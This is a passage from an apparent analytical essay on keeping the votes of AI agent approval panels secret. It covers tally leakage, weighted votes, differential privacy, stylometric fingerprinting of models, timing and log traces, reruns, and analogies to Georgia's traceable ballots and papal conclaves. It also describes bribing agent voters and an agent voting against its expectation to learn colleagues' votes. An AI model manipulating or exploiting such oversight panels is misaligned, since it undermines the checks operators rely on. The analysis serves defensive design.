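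Publishing the tally helps a briber most on panels that usually agree. Suppose an agent's four colleagues each approve 90% of the time. A briber who sees only the outcome can do no better than pay the agent when the action is approved. The agent's yes raises the chance of approval by just 4.9 percentage points, so the agent will probably be paid whichever way it votes. A briber who sees the tally can instead pay only for a unanimous yes, so the agent is paid 66% of the time if it votes yes and never if it votes no. If each colleague is equally likely to vote yes or no, the tally gives the briber no advantage, because voting yes raises the agent's chance of being paid by at most 37.5 points with or without it.

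### When the system publishes only the outcome

Hiding the tally helps a great deal, but when few agents vote, the outcome still reveals something about how each one voted. Camponês and colleagues claim "zero vote leakage" for their design when it releases only the decision. That claim is too strong for a small group. If each agent is equally likely to vote yes or no, learning that a request passed raises the probability that a given agent voted yes from 50% to 69% on a panel of five, compared with 51% in an electorate of 1,001.

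Liu, Lu and colleagues (2018), in *How Private Is Your Voting?*, prove that this leak shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of voters when they are evenly divided, and much faster when they clearly favor one side. They conclude that most elections don't need added noise because the other votes provide enough cover. But their result assumes that the votes are independent and that the observer has no other information, and neither assumption is safe for agents. In a panel of five, the other four votes also provide little cover.

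What the result reveals also depends on the decision rule. Under a unanimity rule, approval reveals that every agent voted yes, while a refusal reveals only that at least one voted no. If five agents each independently approve 90% of the time, every vote is revealed on 59% of requests. A unanimity rule made bribery more expensive in Dal Bó's model, but it also lets the briber confirm that every agent voted as agreed.

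Under majority rule, the agents on the losing side learn the most. If agent 1 on a panel of three votes no and the request passes, the other two must both have voted yes. Ah-Fat and Huth built on their earlier work about participants who choose an input to learn more from the result, which is easy to do on a panel of three. If the other two agents each approve 90% of the time, agent 1 learns both their votes 81% of the time by voting no and 1% of the time by voting yes. An agent that wants to learn the others' votes should therefore vote the opposite of how it expects them to vote. It loses little by doing so, since they will usually outvote it.

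On a panel of five, a single outvoted agent knows only that at least three of the other four disagreed with it. If two outvoted agents share their votes, they can tell that the other three all voted against them. On a panel of nine, four outvoted agents would have to share their votes to learn how the other five voted.

### Repeated votes

Announcing two results for the same request can reveal more than either does alone. Suppose the panel approves a deletion four to one, but agent 5 crashes before the system acts, so the system asks the other four again and they approve it four to zero. If the four voted as before, agent 5 must have cast the earlier no. The same subtraction makes it unsafe to count a self-tallying vote with a ballot missing.

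Language models don't always repeat an answer, which makes the inference slightly less certain. If each of the four remaining agents has a 5% chance of changing its vote, and all five were equally likely to be the dissenter at first, there is about an 83% chance that it was agent 5. If the system replaces agent 5 with agent 6 instead of leaving the seat empty, a change of one in the yes count shows how both of them voted, and an unchanged count shows that they agreed.

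Vote tallies from many requests can together reveal how individual agents tend to vote. For example, software might pick five agents at random for each request from a pool of six, one of which is the cautious agent from the Bayes example. Panels that include the cautious agent average 0.8 no votes, while the panel without it averages 0.25. After 120 requests, anyone with the tallies and membership lists would usually notice the gap and could identify likely dissenters without seeing a ballot. Keeping each panel's membership secret would block this.

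Camponês and colleagues put a ceiling on what a tally can leak in their system if the protected hardware fails to hide it. One tally reveals at most

$$\log_2(\text{number of possible tallies})$$

bits about the votes. Five equal votes can produce six tallies, so the limit is 2.6 bits, not far above the 2.2 bits at even odds. More tallies of the same votes can only add information, and the leak stops growing after at most as many rounds as there are voters. They consider it minimal when all votes have equal weight, because the voters are then indistinguishable. But in their analysis the observer doesn't know exactly whose votes the system counted. In the crash example the observer does know, and equal weights don't protect agent 5.

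### Unequal weights

When votes have unequal weights, the yes total can reveal how every agent voted. If three agents have weights of 1, 2 and 4, the eight possible combinations of votes produce eight different totals, from 0 to 7. A total of 5 means that only the agents with weights 1 and 4 voted yes. Hiding the total doesn't fully solve the problem, because if approval requires a majority of the weight, the agent with weight 4 decides every request alone and the outcome reveals its vote.

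An operator could create the same problem by accident by weighting each agent's vote according to its past record. Under the logarithmic rule, which is the most accurate for independent voters, agents that are right 95%, 90%, 85%, 80% and 70% of the time get weights of 2.94, 2.20, 1.73, 1.39 and 0.85. All 32 combinations of votes then give different totals. For example, a yes total of 6.17 out of 9.11 means that only the most accurate agent voted no.

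Using a few shared weights is safer, but agents can hide only among others with the same weight. If two security agents have weight 4 and three general agents have weight 1, a yes total of 7 means that all three general agents and one security agent approved. An observer trying to identify the agent that did not approve then has two candidates instead of five.

Breckenridge and colleagues tested how much vote totals reveal about individual ballots, using 3,844 proposals from 31 blockchain organisations with token-weighted voting. The individual votes were public, so they could try to reconstruct the ballots from the totals alone and then check the answers. Their program first looks for voters with too many tokens to have supported the losing side. If a voter holds 500 tokens and the no votes total only 300, that voter must have voted yes. The program subtracts such votes and repeats the search.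 Once 45 or fewer voters remain, it looks for combinations of weights that add up to the published totals.

The program identified at least one vote with certainty on 81.0% of the proposals and every vote on 29.2%. Among the 878 proposals with 45 or fewer voters, it recovered all the votes in 791, or 90.1%. It failed to do so in the other 87 only because members with identical weights had voted differently. A panel of five agents is far too small to make this search difficult, so an operator that wants both weighted votes and secrecy shouldn't publish the weighted total.

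### Adding noise, or opening fewer ballots

Statistical agencies often protect people's privacy by adding random errors to published figures. The standard guarantee, differential privacy, limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any published result. Applying it to a small vote produces wrong decisions.

Let the system flip each ballot with probability 25% before counting it. A panel that really voted four to one for approval now refuses the request if at most one of the four yes ballots survives, or if exactly two survive and the no ballot doesn't flip:

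$$0.051 + 0.211 \times 0.75 \approx 0.21.$$

So the noise reverses the decision about 21% of the time. It reverses a unanimous approval 10% of the time and a three-to-two approval 38% of the time. An observer who managed to see agent 2's flipped ballot, and had no prior idea of its vote, could be only 75% sure of that vote. That much privacy doesn't justify so many reversals when the decision is whether to delete a database.

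A trusted program could instead collect the true votes and add noise only to the outcome. Hillebrand, Manurangsi and colleagues (2026), in *Decisive Margins in Differentially Private Voting*, work out how decisive a vote must be for this to be reliable. Their general method names the right winner with probability 1 − γ whenever the number of votes that would have to change to alter the result is at least

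$$\frac{2\ln((m+1)/\gamma)}{\varepsilon}+1.$$

Here *m* is the number of options and ε is the strength of the guarantee, with smaller values giving more privacy. With two options, a 5% risk of error and the same ε as the 25% flips (ln 3, or about 1.1), the formula gives 8.5, so nine votes would have to change. But three changed votes can overturn any decision by five agents, and five can overturn any decision by nine. When each voter adds noise to its own ballot, the margin needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of voters, so it is a small fraction of a national electorate but most or all of a panel.

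Breckenridge and colleagues avoid wrong decisions by publishing the true winner next to a noisy tally. They set the noise so that the tally is within 10% of the total weight 95% of the time. With five equal votes, 10% is half a vote, so an observer can round the noisy figure to the nearest whole number and recover the exact tally 95% of the time. Much larger noise would hide the exact tally, but it would make the published one almost useless, so the system might as well publish only the outcome.

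Their simulated bribes show the same limit. On average, bribery cost 1.5 times as much with the noisy tally as with every vote published, and 2.9 times as much when only the winner was announced. When at least five voters had to switch to change the result, those multiples rose to 4.1 and 14.2. A panel of five with equal votes can never meet that condition, and a panel of nine meets it only when it is unanimous.

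Jamroga and colleagues propose opening randomly chosen ballots only until the winner is statistically clear. A coerced voter can then claim that the ballot the coercer demanded is among the unopened ones. Even if all the ballots agree, their method has to open at least five to keep the risk of error at 10%, and nine to keep it at 1%. Those figures assume that the system may draw the same ballot twice, which is unnecessary with a panel of five. The system can instead open different ballots until three agree, which makes the outcome certain.

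After a unanimous approval, this leaves two of the five ballots closed. If agents approve 90% of requests, an observer can be 96% sure that a particular agent voted yes, instead of 100%, so the agent can deny it, but not very convincingly. Opening ballots one by one also creates a new danger if they contain more than a yes or no. A briber can demand a yes with a confidence score of exactly 83 and look for it among the opened ballots. Jamroga and colleagues describe the same trick in elections with long ballots, where a coercer demands a distinctive pattern of choices.

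### Votes revealed by published election results

Public elections have the same problem on a small scale, and Kuriwaki and colleagues measured it. They studied the 2020 general election in Maricopa County, Arizona, in which 2,089,563 people voted. American voter files list who voted, where and often by which method. If everybody in one of these categories chose the same candidate, anyone can look up their names and know their votes. The researchers counted the voters who would have at least one of their roughly 60 choices exposed with certainty:

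| What officials publish | Voters exposed to everyone | Further voters exposed to a lone dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| Results by precinct | 19 (0.0009%) | 56 |
| Results by precinct and voting method | 1,088 (0.05%) | 1,225 |
| Every anonymous ballot | 3,492 (0.17%) | 2,798 |

The county publishes results by precinct and voting method. Officials can therefore publish a lot about a large election with little risk to most voters, but the risk is concentrated in small groups. Provisional ballots, which officials give to people whose eligibility they still have to check, made up 0.3% of the total. But if the county published every ballot, provisional voters would make up 47% of the exposed voters, because there are so few of them in any precinct. More than a quarter of provisional voters would have a choice exposed.

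Election officials deal with this by merging or hiding small groups. Nevada, New Mexico and Florida require a minimum of between five and thirty votes before publishing results by voting method, and Germany merges precincts with fewer than fifty votes. In Maricopa, Kuriwaki and colleagues found that officials would have to hide groups of up to 31 voters to prevent any vote from being revealed with certainty. By these standards, officials would often refuse to publish an approval panel's results separately.

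North Carolina adds random noise to some of its detailed election results and warns that the apparent winner in the noisy figures may not be the actual winner. Kuriwaki and colleagues consider noise a poor fit for elections because a single vote must be able to decide a close election, while differential privacy requires that no single vote have much effect on the published result.

Merging the tallies from many requests suits agents better. A panel could announce each outcome immediately and publish only a combined count of yes and no votes at the end of the month. If five agents each approve 90% of 20 requests, the chance that all 100 votes are yes is about 1 in 38,000. The public would still learn how often the panel disagrees, but not on which requests. This works only if the system never publishes the separate tallies elsewhere.

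### Copies of one model

All the calculations for unanimous votes assume that agents vote independently, but copies of one model probably don't. In He and Yu's test, a panel of copies did no better than an agent that reviewed its own request. If five copies had each erred as often as that agent, but independently, a three-vote majority would have approved about 5% of the unsafe requests instead of 21%. The most likely explanation is that the copies mostly made the same mistakes.

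A simple model shows what this does to secrecy. Suppose that on some fraction *c* of requests all five agents give the same answer for a shared reason, and on the rest they vote independently. The chance of a unanimous tally becomes

$$c + (1-c)\left(p^5 + (1-p)^5\right).$$

If *c* is 0.39, about the average correlation that Kohli found between the errors of nine different models, the share of votes that are unanimous rises from 6% to 43% when each agent approves half the time, and from 59% to 75% when each approves 90% of the time. *c* is probably higher for copies of one model.

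The operator could use different models, which should disagree more often. But their different tendencies also help an observer guess who dissented, as with the cautious agent. Copies of one model with the same instructions are harder to tell apart, but they won't split very often. If five of them do split four to one, each has a 20% chance of being the dissenter.

The five companies could all end up licensing the same model because it is the best one available. Each company could then guess the other four votes from its own agent's vote, even if the system never published a tally.

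## What do an agent's words, choices and logs reveal?

A system that publishes only the outcome may still reveal how each agent voted. An agent that votes on deleting a database may also write a reason and a confidence score, and the computers running it log when it started, what it read and when it answered. Fellow voters and the requester might see the reasons. Normally only the operator and the companies that supply its models and software can read the logs, but logs leak, and people give them to auditors.

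### Written reasons

Language models have habits of wording and layout, and the regularities that reveal which model produced a text make up that model's fingerprint. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, distinguish a fingerprint from a watermark, which is a signal somebody adds on purpose. They note that identifying a text's source afterwards generally yields a probability rather than proof.

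Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, measured how high that probability can be. They gave the same 799 prompts to one model from each of eight families, including GPT-4.1, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained a simple statistical classifier on the answers to four fifths of the prompts, then tested whether it could identify which model wrote each of the remaining answers. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

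| Text the classifier received | Each answer judged alone | Each answer compared with the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81% | 84% |
| Opening and closing words, formatting, capitals and punctuation removed | 67% | 69% |
| Fully paraphrased by another model | 72% | 75% |
| Paraphrased, then stripped in the same way | 56% | 59% |

Paraphrasing alone does surprisingly little to hide an answer's source. Word choice by itself identified the source of 80% of the original answers, more than any other single clue. Length, layout and punctuation together identified 52%.

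The last column comes from a different method. The researchers turned each answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the text, and subtracted the average embedding of all eight answers to the same prompt. This removes what the answers have in common, mostly the subject, and leaves the differences between the models. On the original texts, it raised the accuracy of embeddings from 66% to 84%. Modarres and colleagues treat the method as a diagnostic tool, because someone with a single text wouldn't have the other models' answers. But it suits a panel particularly well, because five agents that explain their votes on the same request produce the set of answers it needs.

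An observer of a panel has two further advantages. There are only five candidates instead of eight, and if each agent wrote exactly one reason, the observer can work by elimination. If one text is clearly agent 1's, agent 1 didn't write the other four. The study labelled every answer separately and didn't use elimination.

How easily a model can be recognised depends as much on the kind of writing as on the disguise. In one test, the classifier trained on three sets of prompts and then faced a fourth, which contained several kinds of task. It identified 95% of the answers that weighed up a situation and recommended something, but only 36% of those that rewrote a supplied passage and 39% of those that combined four supplied notes. The two lower figures rose to 49% and 53% when the classifier had the other models' answers for comparison. A voting agent recommends a decision but works from a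 fixed bundle of evidence, so its writing resembles both the recommendations and the more restricted tasks. An agent that explains its vote in free prose is probably easier to recognise than one that fills in a form.

Related models are harder to tell apart, though rarely impossible. In these two-way comparisons, guessing would be right half the time:

| Pair | Each answer judged alone | Compared with the other model's answer |
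|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, small and large versions | 61% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, two releases | 67% | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 79% | 88% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | 93% |
| Mistral Small, two releases | 94% | 99% |

Light additional training can also change a model's word choice detectably. Modarres and colleagues gave two models extra training in mathematics and compared each with its original version. The classifier used word choice to tell the versions apart and was right on average 60% of the time for Llama and 70% for Qwen. If five companies license the same model and one fine-tunes its copy, that company's agent may become recognisable. The study did not test identical copies with different instructions, which many panels would probably use.

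Short reasons offer the best protection. About 95% of the answers in the study were longer than 50 words. When the researchers paraphrased and stripped long answers and then cut them to 50 words, the classifier's accuracy fell to between 22% and 27%, depending on which part they kept. The classifier also had the full list of candidates. Needing such a list is a serious limit when tracing an anonymous text on the internet, but less so on a panel, whose members are often known.

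A second study, Żatuchin's *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026), reports a much higher figure. It tested whether a classifier could tell five commercial systems apart by their answers to consumer questions, such as requests for gift ideas. The classifier was right 97.84% of the time from the first 800 characters of a single answer, and 95.79% of the time from formatting statistics alone. Żatuchin, who is affiliated with the company Rankfor.AI, discloses faults in the data. In one part of the collection, a length limit cut off 83% of one system's answers mid-sentence, so the test used only the openings.

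The same study also shows that a fingerprint can fail when the set-up changes. One batch of answers was produced with web search switched on, and many of its prompts asked for sources. A classifier trained on the other batches recognised none of that batch's 120 Grok answers. Somebody who wants to identify agents on a panel would therefore need samples of their writing under similar instructions. A fellow voter on a long-running panel could easily collect these if signed reasons from earlier votes were available.

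A fingerprint doesn't have to be conclusive to do harm. In the earlier example of a four-to-one vote, an observer who knew the agents' tendencies was 88% sure that cautious agent 1 had cast the no. Suppose the dissenter's unsigned reason is public, and a classifier names the right agent 56% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other four at random. If it names agent 1, the probability becomes

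$$\frac{0.88\times0.56}{0.88\times0.56+0.12\times0.11}\approx 0.97.$$

### Bare votes and confidence scores

When an agent gives no reason for its vote, an observer sees only one word, and how much that word reveals depends on the question. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for one-word answers to ten trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, a colour or a city. Bruckner made each request in four languages, usually 30 times in each. Language models are very bad at being random. Asked in English for a number, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53.

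Bruckner compared models by the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. If *P* and *Q* are the two models' answer frequencies, it is

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q)=H\!\left(\tfrac{P+Q}{2}\right)-\tfrac12\big(H(P)+H(Q)\big),$$

where *H* is the information content in bits, as in the calculation for tallies. The result is 0 if the frequencies are identical and 1 if the models never give the same answer. A model that always answers 42 and one that always answers 47 are therefore a full bit apart. When Bruckner split one model's answers to a question into two halves, the halves typically differed by 0.075. Answers from different models typically differed by 0.489.

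Bruckner mainly set out to check whether a commercial service runs the model it advertises. The test accepts the claim if the service's answers are close enough to a trusted sample. The choice of threshold is a compromise between rejecting genuine models and accepting wrong ones, so Bruckner reports the equal error rate, at which both errors are equally frequent. The rate was 23.3% with one question in one language, 10.6% with eight such questions (about 120 answers), 9.5% with 16 (240 answers) and 7.3% with all 40 (about 600 answers). Collecting the study's roughly 326,000 answers cost $34.44.

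A vote reveals much less than a favourite number because it has only two possible values. Suppose one agent approves 90% of requests and another approves 70%. The divergence between them is only 0.047 bits, which is also the average amount one vote reveals about which of them cast it, if both were equally likely beforehand. Somebody who attributes every yes to the first agent and every no to the second would be right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing at random. Singling out one agent on a panel of five takes about 2.3 bits, and a yes or no can contain at most one. A single vote therefore can't identify who cast it without help from the tally or some other record.

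A long voting record might well identify an agent, though this is an inference from Bruckner's result, which concerns answers to open questions, not votes. Suppose a system publishes votes under fixed pseudonyms, and one pseudonym has cast 50 votes. An observer choosing between the same two agents only has to count the approvals. If the observer attributes a record with 41 or more approvals to the agent that approves 90% of the time, and a record with fewer to the other agent, the observer will be right in about 97% of cases.

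Comparing the votes request by request is even more effective. If two agents usually disagree on one request in ten, about five of the 50 requests distinguish them. If each agent also repeats its usual answer 95% of the time, one agent's votes would match the other's usual answers on most of those five requests only about 0.1% of the time. The observer needs to know each agent's usual answers, but can learn them by giving the same requests to the same models.

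Such a record exists only if an agent's votes can be linked to each other, which fresh, unlinked ballots prevent. In a group signature scheme, the tokens that let an auditor trace one member's signatures would create such a record, but only for the auditor.

A confidence score is more likely than the vote itself to reveal which agent cast a ballot. He and Yu's voters submit a score with each vote, and choosing a score is similar to choosing a number between 1 and 100. If agent 1 nearly always reports 92 and agent 2 nearly always reports 85, one ballot is enough to tell them apart. Nobody appears to have tested this on a voting panel, but Bruckner's results make it plausible. An operator could restrict the score to "high" or "low", or leave it out, although He and Yu's decision rule uses it to weight the votes.

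Bruckner excluded models that always produce hidden reasoning before they answer, because their answers come from a different process. The error rates may therefore not apply to these models, which many operators would want to vote on dangerous actions.

### How Georgia's secret ballots became traceable

The clearest warning about logs comes from elections in the US state of Georgia. Voters there choose candidates on a touchscreen, which prints a paper ballot that they feed into a scanner. The scanner saves an electronic record of each ballot without the voter's name, and these records are public so that anyone can check the count. But if the records showed the order in which people voted, anyone who had watched the queue could tell who cast which ballot. To hide the order, the scanner is meant to give each record a random number.

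*DVSorder* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes a flaw, which the researchers had made public in 2022, in ballot scanners that parts of 21 states used. The scanners' record numbers aren't random. In one model, a counter grows by 864,803 with each ballot, and the software keeps only the last six digits. It then replaces each digit according to a fixed table and rearranges the six digits. The record numbers 850934, 437941 and 614932 look unrelated, but reversing the rearrangement and replacement gives 123,870, 988,673 and 853,476, each one step of the counter after the last. The researchers worked out the rule with only pen and paper. Every scanner of the same model follows the same cycle from a different starting point, so anybody who knows the cycle can put the ballots back in order.

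The manufacturer released a software update, but Georgia did not install it across the state. In 2026, Max Springer, a Princeton researcher who doesn't specialise in security, gave the original paper to a coding agent that cost $20 and asked whether the attack would work there. Springer reports in the Center for Information Technology Policy's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) that within a few hours the agent had reconstructed the order of 1.52 million ballots from the May primary. They came from 114 of the 139 counties Springer examined, and made up 98.9% of the in-person ballots in those counties.

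The order of the ballots alone doesn't identify voters, so Springer combined the ballot file with the public list of early voters and sorted both into small groups by day, precinct and party. If only one Democrat from a precinct voted on a particular day, only one ballot could be that person's. The two public files were enough to identify about 1% of early in-person voters with certainty.

For two places, Springer then obtained the scanners' logs and the check-in records, which show when each voter arrived. The agent matched more than half of Heard County's 650 early in-person voters to one specific ballot each, and its matches for the others were off by at most one swap. It got the same result for 1,860 early voters at a busy voting centre in Cherokee County. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia passed on election upgrades* (2026) puts the number of people identified "with fair certainty"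 at more than 2,200. Gabriel Sterling of the Georgia secretary of state's office replied that pairing voters with ballots still involves a fair amount of guessing.

### The same records in an agent system

Suppose a panel's software removes the names from five ballots, gives them new numbers and stores them for later checks. Each of the Georgia records has a counterpart:

| Georgia | Agent panel | What it helps an observer find out |
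|---|---|---|
| Ballot records without names | Stored votes without names | How somebody voted |
| Ballot numbers | Message or ballot numbers | The order of the votes |
| List of early voters | List of agents called for the request | Who could have cast each vote |
| Check-in times | Start and end times of each model call | When each agent answered |
| Scanner log | Log of messages reaching the vote counter | When each vote arrived |
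| Party and precinct | Role, voting weight or version of the instructions | Which agents fit a particular vote |

Call times are the easiest evidence to exploit. Suppose the five agents' model calls end 4.1, 6.0, 6.3, 9.8 and 15.2 seconds after the request, and the anonymous votes arrive at 4.3, 6.2, 6.5, 10.0 and 15.4 seconds. Each vote arrives 0.2 seconds after a call ends, so anyone with both lists can match all five votes to their agents. If the delay varied by more than 0.3 seconds, the observer might confuse the agents that finished at 6.0 and 6.3 seconds, which is the kind of single swap that remained in Heard County.

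Observers could get these times with ordinary access. Bruckner bought answers through an ordinary commercial service and could store the time, delay, provider, token count and cost of each. (A token is a short piece of text, the unit in which providers bill.) Even without times, an observer can use token counts to link a vote to an agent. If only one of the five reasons is 214 tokens long and the bill lists a single call of about that length, the observer can match the two.

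How much the times reveal depends on the voting method. In the two-round protocol, each ballot carries its agent's name and only the vote is hidden, so the arrival time reveals nothing more. A chain of shuffling servers also protects voters, because it mixes the ballots before anyone can read them and so breaks the link between a vote and its arrival time. Timing is most dangerous for designs that publish readable votes and hide only the voters, such as group signatures or the shared wallet's membership proofs. If agent 2's call ends just before an anonymous "no on request 417" appears, anyone who sees both times can infer that agent 2 probably cast it, even if the signature scheme is perfect.

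File timestamps can reveal when someone voted, even if nobody meant to log the time. VotingWorks, a non-profit maker of voting machines, saves each ballot record to a USB drive immediately so that a breakdown can't destroy it, and the file's timestamp shows when the person voted. VotingWorks' *Preserving Voter Privacy* explains that, to hide this, the scanner also gives one or two older records new timestamps whenever it saves a ballot. This works well over a long day of voting, but it would shuffle five ballots only weakly, because the last ballot is always among the three newest files. A panel of agents could instead hold all five votes in memory and write them to disk together in random order. A crash before then would lose the votes, but agents can vote again more easily than people at a polling station.

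Stored reasoning, which has no counterpart in Georgia, is a greater threat to anonymity than anything the scanners there kept. Before it votes, an agent may write several pages about whether a backup exists and conclude that it should refuse. Anyone who can read that text next to the agent's name can tell how it meant to vote without matching any records. The operator can usually do this, and the model's provider and any company that monitors the agents for the operator may be able to as well.

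### Running the vote again

Rerunning agents on an old request can help an operator find a weak voter. It can also show someone without the logs how an agent voted, but that person needs the agent's model, instructions, settings and evidence.

This works only to the extent that a model gives the same answer when asked the same question again. Bruckner asked each question three more times at temperature 0, the setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next token. When the answers came from the same provider, they were all identical in 90.4% of cases. When Bruckner pooled answers from different providers, the figure fell to 84.5%, because providers run the same model on different hardware and software. At temperature 1, which allows more variety, the most common answer typically made up 71% of the answers.

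Rerunning a vote through another provider is also risky because the model may differ slightly. Bruckner cites a 2025 audit in which Gao and colleagues found that 11 of 31 commercial services running Llama models gave answers that did not match those of the developer's own version.

It isn't clear whether votes would be more repeatable than Bruckner's one-word answers. A vote has only two possible values, so small differences in wording often won't change it. But an agent that searches and reasons for several minutes has many chances to proceed differently each time. The evidence may also have changed, since an agent that looks for a backup today may find one that didn't exist when it voted.

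Several reruns are more informative than one, especially together with a tally. Suppose agent 2 refuses the deletion in 95 of 100 reruns, and each of the other four approves it in 95 of 100. The published tally was four to one. If the agents vote independently, the probability that agent 2 cast the no is

$$\frac{0.95^5}{0.95^5+4\times0.05^2\times0.95^3}\approx 0.99.$$

So the operator could work out this vote almost with certainty, even after deleting every ballot. On a borderline request, where each agent approves in about half of the reruns, the operator would learn almost nothing beyond the tally.

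Rerunning the vote is more useful for punishing an agent's owner than for buying a vote. A company that suspects B of voting against it may be satisfied with 99%. A briber needs to know how B's agent voted after the bribe, but B could have changed the agent's instructions for that one vote. Rerunning the old instructions would show only how the agent normally votes.

An operator that runs every agent on the panel has everything it needs to identify a voter, but few other observers do. On a panel with five owners, company A has the evidence because its own agent received the same bundle. It may also know which model company B uses, but it probably doesn't know B's instructions. The requester knows what it asked for but may not know what the voters found when they inspected the system. Keeping instructions private is therefore a simple way to protect voters from outsiders. Voters also become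 harder to identify over time as developers update and withdraw models, but those changes prevent an auditor from rerunning an old vote.

### What each defence costs an auditor

Officials and campaigners in Georgia disagree about whether to restrict traceable records or stop making them. *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections* (Brumback, 2026) reports that the secretary of state's office told counties to pass on requests for certain records so it could black out the problematic information. The office was also working with a supplier to scramble the order of the ballots before release. Marilyn Marks, who runs the campaign group Coalition for Good Governance, argued that the state should stop recording the identifiers, because insiders and suppliers would still have access to them under the restrictions. State officials said there was neither the money nor the time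 to update the software before the November election.

Georgia audits its results by comparing a sample of paper ballots with the electronic count. Counties send their ballot records to VotingWorks, which helps run the audit. On 13 November, Marks and two other plaintiffs asked a court to stop VotingWorks from accepting traceable files, according to the Coalition for Good Governance's *GA lawsuit seeks to stop the spread of traceable ballot records* (2026). VotingWorks says it removes an identifier before the files reach its server, but the plaintiffs say this often leaves the ballots traceable. Either way, an audit that needs individual ballots creates another copy of them, and the same would happen if an outside firm audited a panel of agents.

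The simplest way to prevent a panel's agents from being recognised by their wording is to collect no reasons. But that makes a bad approval hard to investigate. If an agent approved a deletion when there was no backup, for example, the auditor can't tell whether it overlooked the missing backup or knew about it and approved anyway. Having agents choose from a short list of standard reasons, such as "no restorable backup" or "requester lacks permission", keeps some of that information without revealing their writing style. Their choices could still identify them, though, since an agent instructed to check backups would choose the backup reason more often than other agents.

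An operator could also pass every reason through one common rewriter so that nobody recognises the writing style. The results of Modarres and colleagues show that this hides little unless the rewriter also strips the formatting, and even then their classifier was right more than half the time. The rewriter must preserve what a reason is about, so it can't hide a specialist's choice of subject. It might also turn "I found no backup" into "backups may be incomplete", and an auditor who saw only the new version could not tell whether the voting agent or the rewriter had made the mistake. Keeping encrypted originals for the auditor solves this, but it also preserves the evidence of authorship that the rewriter was meant to hide.

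Releasing all five votes together, in random order and at a fixed time, prevents outsiders from matching votes to call times. The auditor loses very little if the system stores the original times securely. If the system discards them, the auditor loses a way to detect manipulation. For example, five votes that arrive within a few milliseconds of one another might all come from one program impersonating the agents. The shuffle must use a cryptographically secure source of random numbers, since a shuffle that uses a homemade source may be as easy to undo as Georgia's. Batching doesn't hide the votes from the host system, which sees them before it shuffles them.

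Of these defences, only deletion can protect a vote from the operator, and it works only if every copy is deleted. Crimmins and colleagues point out that a software update to Georgia's scanners protects future elections but not records that are already public. An agent's reasoning may likewise remain in a backup, at the model's provider or in a monitoring service. For systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, early deletion could also breach the duty to keep logs.

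Even if the operator erases all the ballots and reasoning, anyone with the evidence bundle and the agents' instructions can rerun the vote. Destroying either one would prevent this, but an auditor then couldn't judge whether approving the deletion was reasonable at the time. If the operator keeps both, the auditor can use reruns to find a weak voter, but anyone else who obtains the files can work out who probably voted no.

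## How human committees keep a small ballot secret

Human committees have much less to erase than a panel of agents. A paper ballot carries only a few marks, and once it is burned, the only record of the vote may be the voter's memory. But people recognise handwriting, watch one another's hands and talk afterwards, so committees that care about secrecy have adopted fussy rules, most of which prevent a specific kind of leak.

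### Disguised handwriting and burnt ballots

Cardinals elect a pope under the rules in John Paul II's *Universi Dominici Gregis* (1996). Each cardinal writes a name on a ballot paper, legibly but "as far as possible in handwriting that cannot be identified as his." He folds the paper twice, carries it to the altar in full view, and drops it into an urn. Three scrutineers, chosen by lot, count the folded ballots, open them and read out the names. Three revisers, also chosen by lot, check the count.

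| Rule | Leak it closes |
|---|---|
| Officials leave the chapel before anyone writes | An outsider watches a cardinal write |
| Each cardinal disguises his handwriting | A scrutineer recognises it |
| A scrutineer shakes the urn before the count | The order of the ballots matches the order in which the cardinals voted |
| The scrutineers count the ballots while they are still folded, and burn them all if the number is wrong | An invalid vote still reveals how people voted |
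| The ballots of sick cardinals go into the same urn | Two or three votes stand out from the rest |
| The scrutineers burn the ballots and the cardinals' notes | Someone compares the handwriting later |
| Nobody may bring in a recording device | A recording survives the fire |

The rule about sick cardinals deals with the problem that exposed provisional voters in Maricopa County. Three cardinals take a locked box to the sickrooms, and the scrutineers add its contents to the urn before they shake it. A cardinal too ill to write still has to reveal his choice to another cardinal.

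A cardinal could try to prove his vote to a briber by writing the name in an unusual way they had agreed on. But only the six scrutineers and revisers handle the open ballots, so a briber among the 133 cardinals who voted in 2025 would have had a 4.5% chance of being one of them. The rules also make any promise to vote a certain way void, and the penalty for making one is excommunication.

After the election, the cardinal in charge of the Church's affairs writes down the result of each round and seals it in an envelope, which nobody may open without the pope's permission. This is the only record that survives, and it contains only tallies, so even the pope can't learn from it who voted for whom. An auditor who opens an agent's sealed vote, by contrast, learns how that agent voted.

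### One black ball

Many gentlemen's clubs and Masonic lodges have voted on new members with balls instead of handwritten ballots. Each member takes a white ball for yes or a black one for no and drops it into a covered box. The others can see who is voting and hear a single ball fall, but they can't see its colour. When everyone has voted, someone opens the box and shows the balls to the room.

Under the strictest club rules, one black ball keeps a candidate out. Members have to get along for years, so each has a veto, and secrecy lets them use it without starting a quarrel.

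A veto also lets one mistaken vote exclude a candidate. Suppose each member drops the wrong ball one time in fifty. With 12 voters, a candidate everyone likes would get at least one black ball 22% of the time. In 1879 the Travellers Club in London had two rules that reduced this risk. With 12 to 17 voters, one black ball excluded a candidate only if it appeared again in a second vote. With 18 or more, it took two black balls, and there was no second vote. If the mistakes are independent, the first rule with 12 voters and the second with 18 would each exclude about 5% of candidates everyone likes.

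The ballot box hides each member's hand but shows the tally, so a unanimous vote reveals how everyone voted. If one ball is black, the members will wonder who cast it. A second vote makes this worse, because if one member goes home before it and the black ball disappears, that member becomes the obvious suspect.

### Coloured ballots at the United Nations

The UN Security Council has fifteen members and recommends each new secretary-general to the General Assembly. A candidate needs nine votes and no veto from the five permanent members: Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States. Before the formal vote, the council holds straw polls in which each member marks every candidate "encouraged", "discouraged" or "no opinion expressed".

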